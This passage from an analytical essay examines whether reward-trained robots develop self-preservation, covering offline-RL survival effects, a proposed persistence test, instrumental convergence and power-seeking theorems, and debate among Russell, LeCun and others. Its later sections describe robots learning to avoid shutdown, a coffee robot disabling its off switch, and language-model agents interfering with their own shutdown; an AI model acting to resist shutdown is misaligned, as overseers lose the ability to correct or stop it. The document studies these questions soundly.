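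More varied training is the obvious remedy. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level during testing. The delivery robot might need more than 2%, because taking the long way loses only part of the return, while missing a coin can lose a level's whole reward.

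Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training situations by the robot's *regret*, the gap between its return in a situation and the best return possible there. An adversarial program looks for situations where this gap is largest. A delivery robot that always avoided stairs would keep meeting railings, and would lose the full 1.67 points each time instead of an average of 0.017. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return after deployment is within ε of the best possible, provided training could include the same situations.

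In experiments with simulated grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal. These methods also assume that the trainer can simulate situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, such as a staircase with a railing, and reward the robot correctly in them.

### Staying upright with the wrong reward

A robot can also keep protecting itself because of how its algorithm treats unfamiliar situations. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot test actions itself. It might overestimate the return of an action that the recordings never show, so many offline algorithms are *pessimistic*, meaning they assume a low return for actions that lead outside the recorded situations.

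Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this can keep a simulated robot upright even if the reward labels in the recordings are wrong. They worked with Hopper, the one-legged robot, whose recordings stop when it falls. For the tests with wrong labels, they also removed the last step of each fall, so the recordings contained nothing about what happens after the robot tips too far.

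Suppose every reward label is 0, but the algorithm allows for rewards between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the lowest possible return is −100. If leaning a certain way takes the hopper outside the recorded situations in ten steps, and the algorithm assigns the lowest possible return from there, the lean has a value of about −90. Staying balanced within the recorded situations has a value of 0, so the algorithm chooses balance even though the labels give no reward for it.

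Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the labelled reward among policies that keep the robot within the recorded situations in the long run. If almost all of these policies are also good at the task, the reward labels matter little. This was roughly true of many Hopper recordings, in which longer attempts also earned more reward.

In one experiment, the recordings came from a hopper that moved at random and fell after 22 steps on average. The table shows how many of a possible 1,000 steps the hoppers lasted when trained with each of four offline algorithms. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

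| Reward labels | ATAC | PSPI | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, falls included | 79 | 99 | 109 | 48 |
| True, falls removed | 567 | 517 | 15 | 17 |
| All zero | 714 | 355 | 137 | 42 |
| Random | 553 | 514 | 13 | 28 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 959 | 749 | 12 | 6 |

With ATAC, the hopper lasted nine times as long with zero rewards as with the true ones, but most of this difference seems to come from removing the falls from the zero-reward recordings. When the researchers also removed falls from the recordings with true rewards, the hopper lasted 567 steps, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

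The last row is more surprising. Hopper's true reward includes a survival bonus, so reversing its sign deducts reward for as long as the robot stays up. In ordinary training, a robot can learn to fall under such a reward, as the pendulum learned to tip over. Here, the recordings never showed that a fall would end the deductions. The reversed reward also discouraged fast movement, which may have made balancing easier.

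The effect depends on the algorithm and the data. Li and colleagues' proof covers ATAC and PSPI, while the hoppers trained with IQL and CQL mostly fell early. The researchers also chose each algorithm's settings by testing them against the true reward, which gave the learners with wrong labels some indirect help. With HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose recordings all last the full 1,000 steps, wrong labels mostly produced policies no better than those in the recordings.

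The robot survives without having survival as a goal, because the algorithm keeps it close to what the recordings contain. This protects the robot only if the recordings show it staying safe, so Li and colleagues removed the falls from them. If the fallen position had counted as familiar, the hopper could have met the constraint by lying down.

A delivery robot trained offline could therefore stay cautious even after retraining. If its recordings contained no trips past the stairs, the algorithm might avoid the short route regardless of the reward labels. The trainer would need new recordings, perhaps of a robot driving past the railing. This avoidance would not be instrumental, because it would not weaken when damage stopped reducing reward.

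### A persistence test for robots

None of these experiments trains a robot while damage interrupts its task, then removes the interruption and measures how much the robot still avoids damage. Simulating the delivery robot's two routes would be enough for such a test.

The robot would earn one point per parcel, with no survival bonus and no penalty for damage or contact. On the short route, it would fall and break an axle on 5% of trips, and the long route becomes the better choice once that risk exceeds about 2%. A broken robot would stay where it was until time ran out, so it would lose only the points for parcels it could no longer deliver.

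To remove the interruption, the simulator would return a fallen robot to the top of the stairs one step later, in working order. Even a trip with a fall would then take 11 steps, compared with 12 by the long route. A railing would be less suitable because it prevents the fall, and the test requires that falls can still happen but no longer matter.

The robot would also need a way to know this, such as a lamp that is lit when repairs are immediate. During training, the robot would learn the lamp's meaning at another hazard, such as a wet patch of floor that sometimes jams its wheels, but would never see the lamp lit at the stairs. The researchers would then freeze the policy, light the lamp at the stairs and count how often the robot still took the long way.

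Three groups of robots would make the result easier to interpret.

| Group | Training at the stairs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Falls always interrupt the task, lamp off | Measures persistence |
| Harmless falls | Falls never interrupt the task | Shows how often robots take the long route for other reasons |
| Mixed | As in the main group, but with the lamp lit and repairs immediate in 2% of episodes | Shows whether a little variety removes the habit |

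If the main group takes the long route on a share A of trips with the lamp off and a share B with it lit, and the group with harmless falls does so on a share C, then

persistence = (B − C)/(A − C).

Persistence is 0 if the avoidance disappears when damage stops mattering and 1 if it continues unchanged. If A is 95%, B is 60% and C is 10%, persistence is 0.59.

A high value could still mean that the robot did not connect the lamp with the stairs. Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little further training. So after the frozen test, the researchers could briefly train the main group with the lamp lit and compare how quickly it switches to the short route with how quickly new robots learn it. They should also light the lamp in an ordinary corridor, in case the robot is simply reacting to an unfamiliar sight.

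Another version would give the robot a memory, so that it could discover for itself that falls had become harmless. It might not act on this discovery. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent that had learned to follow an expert kept following a misleading partner, even though the agent received its own negative rewards as an input.

The measurement should count the routes the robot takes rather than rely on its value estimates. Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent had learned different proxies in the part that chose actions and the part that estimated values. Each group would also need several training runs, because chance can decide which of two equally successful policies a run produces.

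A physical version could avoid broken axles by replacing the stairs with a low, padded step. Software could simulate the damage by switching off the motors after a fall, much as the Khepera's program simulated an empty battery. To make falls harmless to the task, the researchers would only have to turn that software off and lift the robot back onto the step.

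## Is this a case of convergent self-preservation?

The delivery robot keeps away from the stairs because it can't deliver parcels with a broken axle. Some AI researchers expect the same reasoning to apply to almost any capable machine, whatever its goal, and to being switched off as well as breaking. If they are right, staying intact is a *convergent instrumental goal*, a subgoal that serves a wide range of final goals. The robot experiments support a weak version of this idea, that robots with different tasks learn to avoid dangers they have met before. The experiments don't show that a robot can foresee a new threat or would resist a person trying to switch it off.

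### The chess robot and the coffee robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of his examples is a robot built only to play chess. According to his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot will act strongly to prevent being turned off or destroyed, because it could then play no more chess.

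The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that Bostrom's wording combines two claims. The first is that certain things would help an agent achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue those things.

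Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses a robot that fetches coffee. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he writes that such a machine needs no survival instinct, because wanting to stay in operation follows from having a purpose at all. Russell's lecture slides compress this into two premises and a conclusion: the robot must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it is dead, and so it must disable its off switch. Spelled out, the argument needs more premises:

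1. The machine chooses actions by how well they serve its goal.
2. It can still make progress towards that goal.
3. It would make less progress if it stopped working.
4. It can do something to make stopping less likely.
5. It has worked out, or learned, that stopping would cost progress and that it can do something about it.
6. Protecting itself costs less progress than it saves, and nothing else in its goal rules it out.

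If all of these conditions hold, the machine will protect itself. The short version of the argument omits most of them. However, *Arbital*-style summaries of Russell's slogan, *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, do mention that the agent must understand how no longer operating relates to not getting the coffee.

Omohundro supports the first premise with an argument from economics. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources. He expects a machine that can improve itself to remove such flaws until it acts like a rational economic agent. A trained robot doesn't have to improve itself in this way, because the training algorithm already favours behaviour that earns more reward.

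The reward a robot gives up to protect itself is easy to overlook. In a 2019 public exchange, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a toy problem in which a robot earns reward only for coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell says that the best policy always includes pressing the button, however small the risk. That is true if pressing it has no downside. If it delays the coffee by one step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the robot should press it only if the risk of being switched off exceeds 1%. The delivery robot's choice between two routes past the stairs has the same kind of threshold.

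### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked which actions are best under most reward functions in a fixed environment.

Suppose the delivery robot stands at a fork. If it turns left, it falls down the stairs and lies broken for ever. If it turns right, it enters a corridor to rooms A and B, and it can stay in either room for ever. Each of these three final states has a reward per step. The robot maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, so only its final state matters.

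If the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them to the two rooms and lying broken. In two of these, lying broken gets the 3, so driving off the stairs is best. In the other four, one of the rooms gets the 3, so turning right is best. With n rooms instead of two, turning right is best in n/(n + 1) of the arrangements, which is 99% for 99 rooms.

The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes the broken state the best place to end up, swapping that state's reward with room A's makes room A the best. Each reward function that favours breaking therefore has a partner that favours staying intact, and extra rooms add more that favour staying intact.

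Turner and colleagues also define the *power* of a state as, roughly, the reward the robot could get from there by acting optimally, averaged over reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the corridor has a power of 2/3, because the robot can pick the better of two rooms. Breaking reduces the power to 1/2, because the robot then has nothing to choose between.

The result applies to the video game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts kill the player's character. If the rules of movement stay the same but the scoring changes, it is still best under most scoring rules not to run straight into a ghost, because death leads to a single "game over" state, while a living character can settle into thousands of other patterns.

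### What "most" and "optimal" assume

"Most" refers to a count of rearranged reward functions, each weighted equally. Trainers don't choose rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others.

Suppose a trainer deducts one point for every step a robot spends in any of 99 rooms and stops counting when the robot breaks. The broken state then has a reward of 0 and every room has −1. The 0 could go to any of the 100 states, and in 99 of those arrangements the robot should avoid the stairs. The trainer has picked the one in which it should drive off them and break. If the trainer instead gives positive rewards for work and nothing after a breakdown, staying intact is best under every such reward function. So the theorem is of little use for predicting what a particular robot should do, because its trainer has usually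 settled that by choosing the sign of the rewards.

The result also assumes a farsighted robot. If γ is 0, the robot at the fork considers only its next reward, which is for either lying broken or standing in the corridor, so turning left is best in half of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues have another theorem that covers every discount factor, but it requires the safe branch to contain an exact copy of what the dangerous branch offers, a condition few realistic environments meet.

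"Optimal" means that the policy earns the highest possible return in an environment with a finite number of situations. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to hold for these policies too. Training fell short of optimal in the *Doom* cave, for example, where the game character kept leaping to the bottom although a safer policy would have earned more.

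Later theorems by Turner and Tadepalli (2022) and by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) also concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and the 2023 work deals with trained agents. According to Thorstad, none of these results establishes that agents would pursue power itself. That gap is serious for an argument about AI taking over, but it matters less here because a robot that avoids breaking is keeping its options open.

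Thorstad raises another difficulty for trained agents. A training algorithm optimises the reward, but the agent it produces may or may not optimise anything itself. A robot's policy can therefore score well because it avoids the stairs, even if the robot never compares a future in which it works with one in which it is broken. The theorem would correctly describe the robot's behaviour but not the process that produces it.

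### How far the robots support the thesis

The best argument for convergence from robots is that quite different tasks lead to similar caution. The Khepera robot, scored for driving fast in the open, evolved to recharge. Simulated walkers without a survival bonus learned to stay on their feet, and a game character looking for a coin learned to avoid monsters. Turner and colleagues mention a related result from Atari games, where avoiding death helps both an agent that tries to complete the game and one that only seeks out surprises.

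These rewards have little in common, and none was given for staying intact. The learning methods also differed, from evolution to adjusting value estimates, which fits Omohundro's claim that the system's design doesn't matter.

But the comparison is loose, because the bodies, the dangers and the rules for ending an attempt also differed. A direct test of convergence would change only the task, keeping the robot and the danger the same. The Khepera that later collected objects comes closest, since it still recharged after its task changed, but engineers had written its recharging behaviour in advance. Walking is weak evidence because staying upright is part of the task.

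One argument against convergent self-preservation is that caution depended on the reward design. It disappeared when damage carried no penalty, as when a robot arm dropped a plate or a game character jumped down a cave. It reversed when stopping ended a stream of penalties, and characters in a team game learned to sacrifice themselves for a shared reward. If self-preservation were a general tendency of goal-directed machines, changing the sign of the reward should not be enough to reverse it.

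A defender of Bostrom's thesis can answer that it predicts these exceptions, because it covers a wide range of goals and situations but not all of them. The pendulum made no further progress by staying up, and the sacrificed character's goal could still be achieved after it was gone. This answer is correct, but it makes the experiments less informative. If a learner avoids damage when damage reduces its reward and accepts damage otherwise, that shows only that training works. The thesis adds something only if damage reduces reward under most of the reward functions people actually use, and nobody has surveyed them.

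The Khepera that followed its relocated lamps did not understand where its power came from. A robot that estimates its expected reward can at least anticipate a loss, but the estimate is a single number. It would drop just as far if a locked door kept an undamaged robot from working, so it doesn't represent the robot's survival separately from the reward it expects from working.

Omohundro's argument needs more than this. His examples include neural networks and genetic algorithms, but he expects trouble from systems that can model the future effects of their actions and reason about them. *Fetch the Coffee*, a LessWrong essay, likewise says that a robot vacuum cleaner with a coffee-fetching routine is not the kind of system that warrants serious concern, even if it sometimes burns someone. A trained robot falls between a hard-coded machine and a planner. Nobody programmed its caution, but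 that caution may still be a fixed response to sensor input.

### Objections to the thesis, and some replies

In the 2019 debate, Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, objected that the coffee robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee. The delivery robot fits this objection, since it has no reward left to lose after its last parcel. But the objection applies only to goals that can be completed. A robot with an endless supply of parcels always has more reward to lose, and most supporters of the thesis have such open-ended goals in mind.

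LeCun also argued that nobody would be foolish enough to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, any more than they would build a car without brakes. Russell replied that Facebook, LeCun's own employer, had already put a wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, since it had stopped maximising clicks because that was the wrong objective. Experience with robots supports Russell on the narrow point that trainers overlook things. For example, the trainers of the parkour robot did not think to limit its current, although this omission made the robot less protective of itself.

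LeCun also argues that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives. He cites orangutans, which are not social animals and show no urge to dominate. That example concerns dominance, though, and orangutans do avoid getting hurt. For a robot that maximises its return, a point of return lost through a breakdown counts as much as a point deducted by a penalty. In practice he may still be partly right, because credit assignment is harder for a breakdown than for an immediate penalty.

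The neuroscientist Tony Zador questioned whether disabling humans would be the best way to secure the coffee, since people might retaliate and a robot might have many other ways to survive. Russell answered that he had only stated the best policy for the problem as he defined it. Both are right, because the reward can make self-protection worthwhile, but the available actions determine its form. The Khepera, for example, could keep running only by driving to a lit corner.

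A more basic objection is that a program's goals don't extend beyond the problem an engineer has defined. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) argues that a chess program searches through chess positions, and that its goal has no meaning outside them. It could not set out to protect its power supply, because no chess move does that. The essay also raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space, which includes those that control robots. A robot can drive over the edge of a staircase, and doing so changes its reward, so that danger is part of its problem. An off switch on its back may not be part of the problem if none of the robot's sensors or actions involve it.

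Philosophers have concentrated on the step from saying that something is useful to an agent to saying that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, a robot's reward may have several terms, and a large penalty for touching people could outweigh any benefit from blocking a hand that reaches for its switch. He also criticises the theorem for assuming nothing about designers. An average over all possible rewards doesn't show what machines will do given the choices designers actually make, which is what people want to know.

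In Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*'s approach to the same question, decision theory is applied to agents with randomly selected desires.

As Thorstad summarises the result, if one assumes little about the designers, the only remaining tendencies are for agents to keep their options open, keep their current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Self-protection still fits this much narrower thesis, because a broken robot has hardly any options.

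*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) is one of two recent papers that restate the thesis without referring to drives. It uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, meaning what must be the case for a given end to be achieved. A bed must be stable and roughly level for people to sleep on it, although nothing in the nature of wood requires that. Similarly, a robot must stay in working order to deliver parcels for years. Fourie concludes that designers should manage instrumental goals as structural features of such machines, because they can't remove them like a software bug. He separates these cases from accidental ones, where unrelated causes produce similar behaviour. The simulated hopper that stayed upright under a reversed reward looks like an accidental case, since its caution came from the learning algorithm's pessimism rather than its task.

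Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, also traces the behaviour to the combination of goal, environment and available actions, not to an inner will to continue. He argues that the incentive changes when the environment does. The robot experiments support this claim for incentives during training. However, a trained policy can keep its old behaviour after the environment changes, as with the agents that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

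### Familiar damage, new threats and shutdown

"Self-preservation" can refer to three abilities that need very different evidence.

| Claim about the robot | What it would have to do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It avoids familiar damage | Keep away from a danger that cost reward in training | Several simulated robots, and the Khepera with its simulated battery |
| It avoids new threats by foresight | Work out that something unfamiliar would stop it from working | Simulated robots that predicted falls a few steps ahead |
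| It resists deliberate shutdown | Act to prevent a person from switching it off | None from robots trained only on task reward |

The evidence reaches the avoidance of familiar damage, with the reservation that most of the "damage" was a rule in a program.

A robot would show foresight if it avoided a danger unlike any in its training the first time it met one. If the delivery robot had only ever lost reward on stairs, it would have to stop at an open lift shaft because it predicted that a fall would end its deliveries. The walking characters in *DeepMimic* recovered from pushes they had never practised, but falling over was a familiar danger. Thomas and colleagues' robots could predict falls, but engineers had told them which states counted as failures, and the robots had learned how falls happen by falling.

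No experiment described so far gave a robot an off switch it could protect, but ordinary training could produce a simple form of resistance to shutdown without any foresight. Suppose a guard in one corridor switches the delivery robot off on 5% of its trips, and the robot earns nothing more in that episode. A detour around the guard takes two extra steps, which is worthwhile if the risk of being switched off exceeds about 2%. The robot would learn to avoid the guard the same way it learned to avoid the stairs, without knowing what a guard or a switch is.

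The trainer could prevent this by treating the switch-off as a timeout, so that the robot lost no future reward and the shorter route past the guard was better. According to Chin, earlier researchers had already set out indifference to interruption as a design aim. This remedy changes what the robot learns from reward. It might not restrain a system that planned for itself and concluded that it couldn't deliver parcels while switched off.

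Fourie suggests shortening a machine's planning horizon, which would make self-preservation less necessary to its goal. This would also make the machine more reckless, because future losses from damage, as well as from shutdown, would count less in its planning. The delivery robot accepts a far higher risk on the stairs when its discount factor is low.

Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. If a person reaches for the switch, the machine can infer that it was about to do something wrong, so being switched off serves its purpose. A robot trained only on task reward has no such uncertainty, because it earns one point for a parcel regardless of what the person at the switch wants.

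Chin reviews tests in which some language-model agents interfered with their own shutdown. But such models learn from large amounts of human writing as well as from rewards, so we can't tell from their behaviour what task reward alone would teach a robot.
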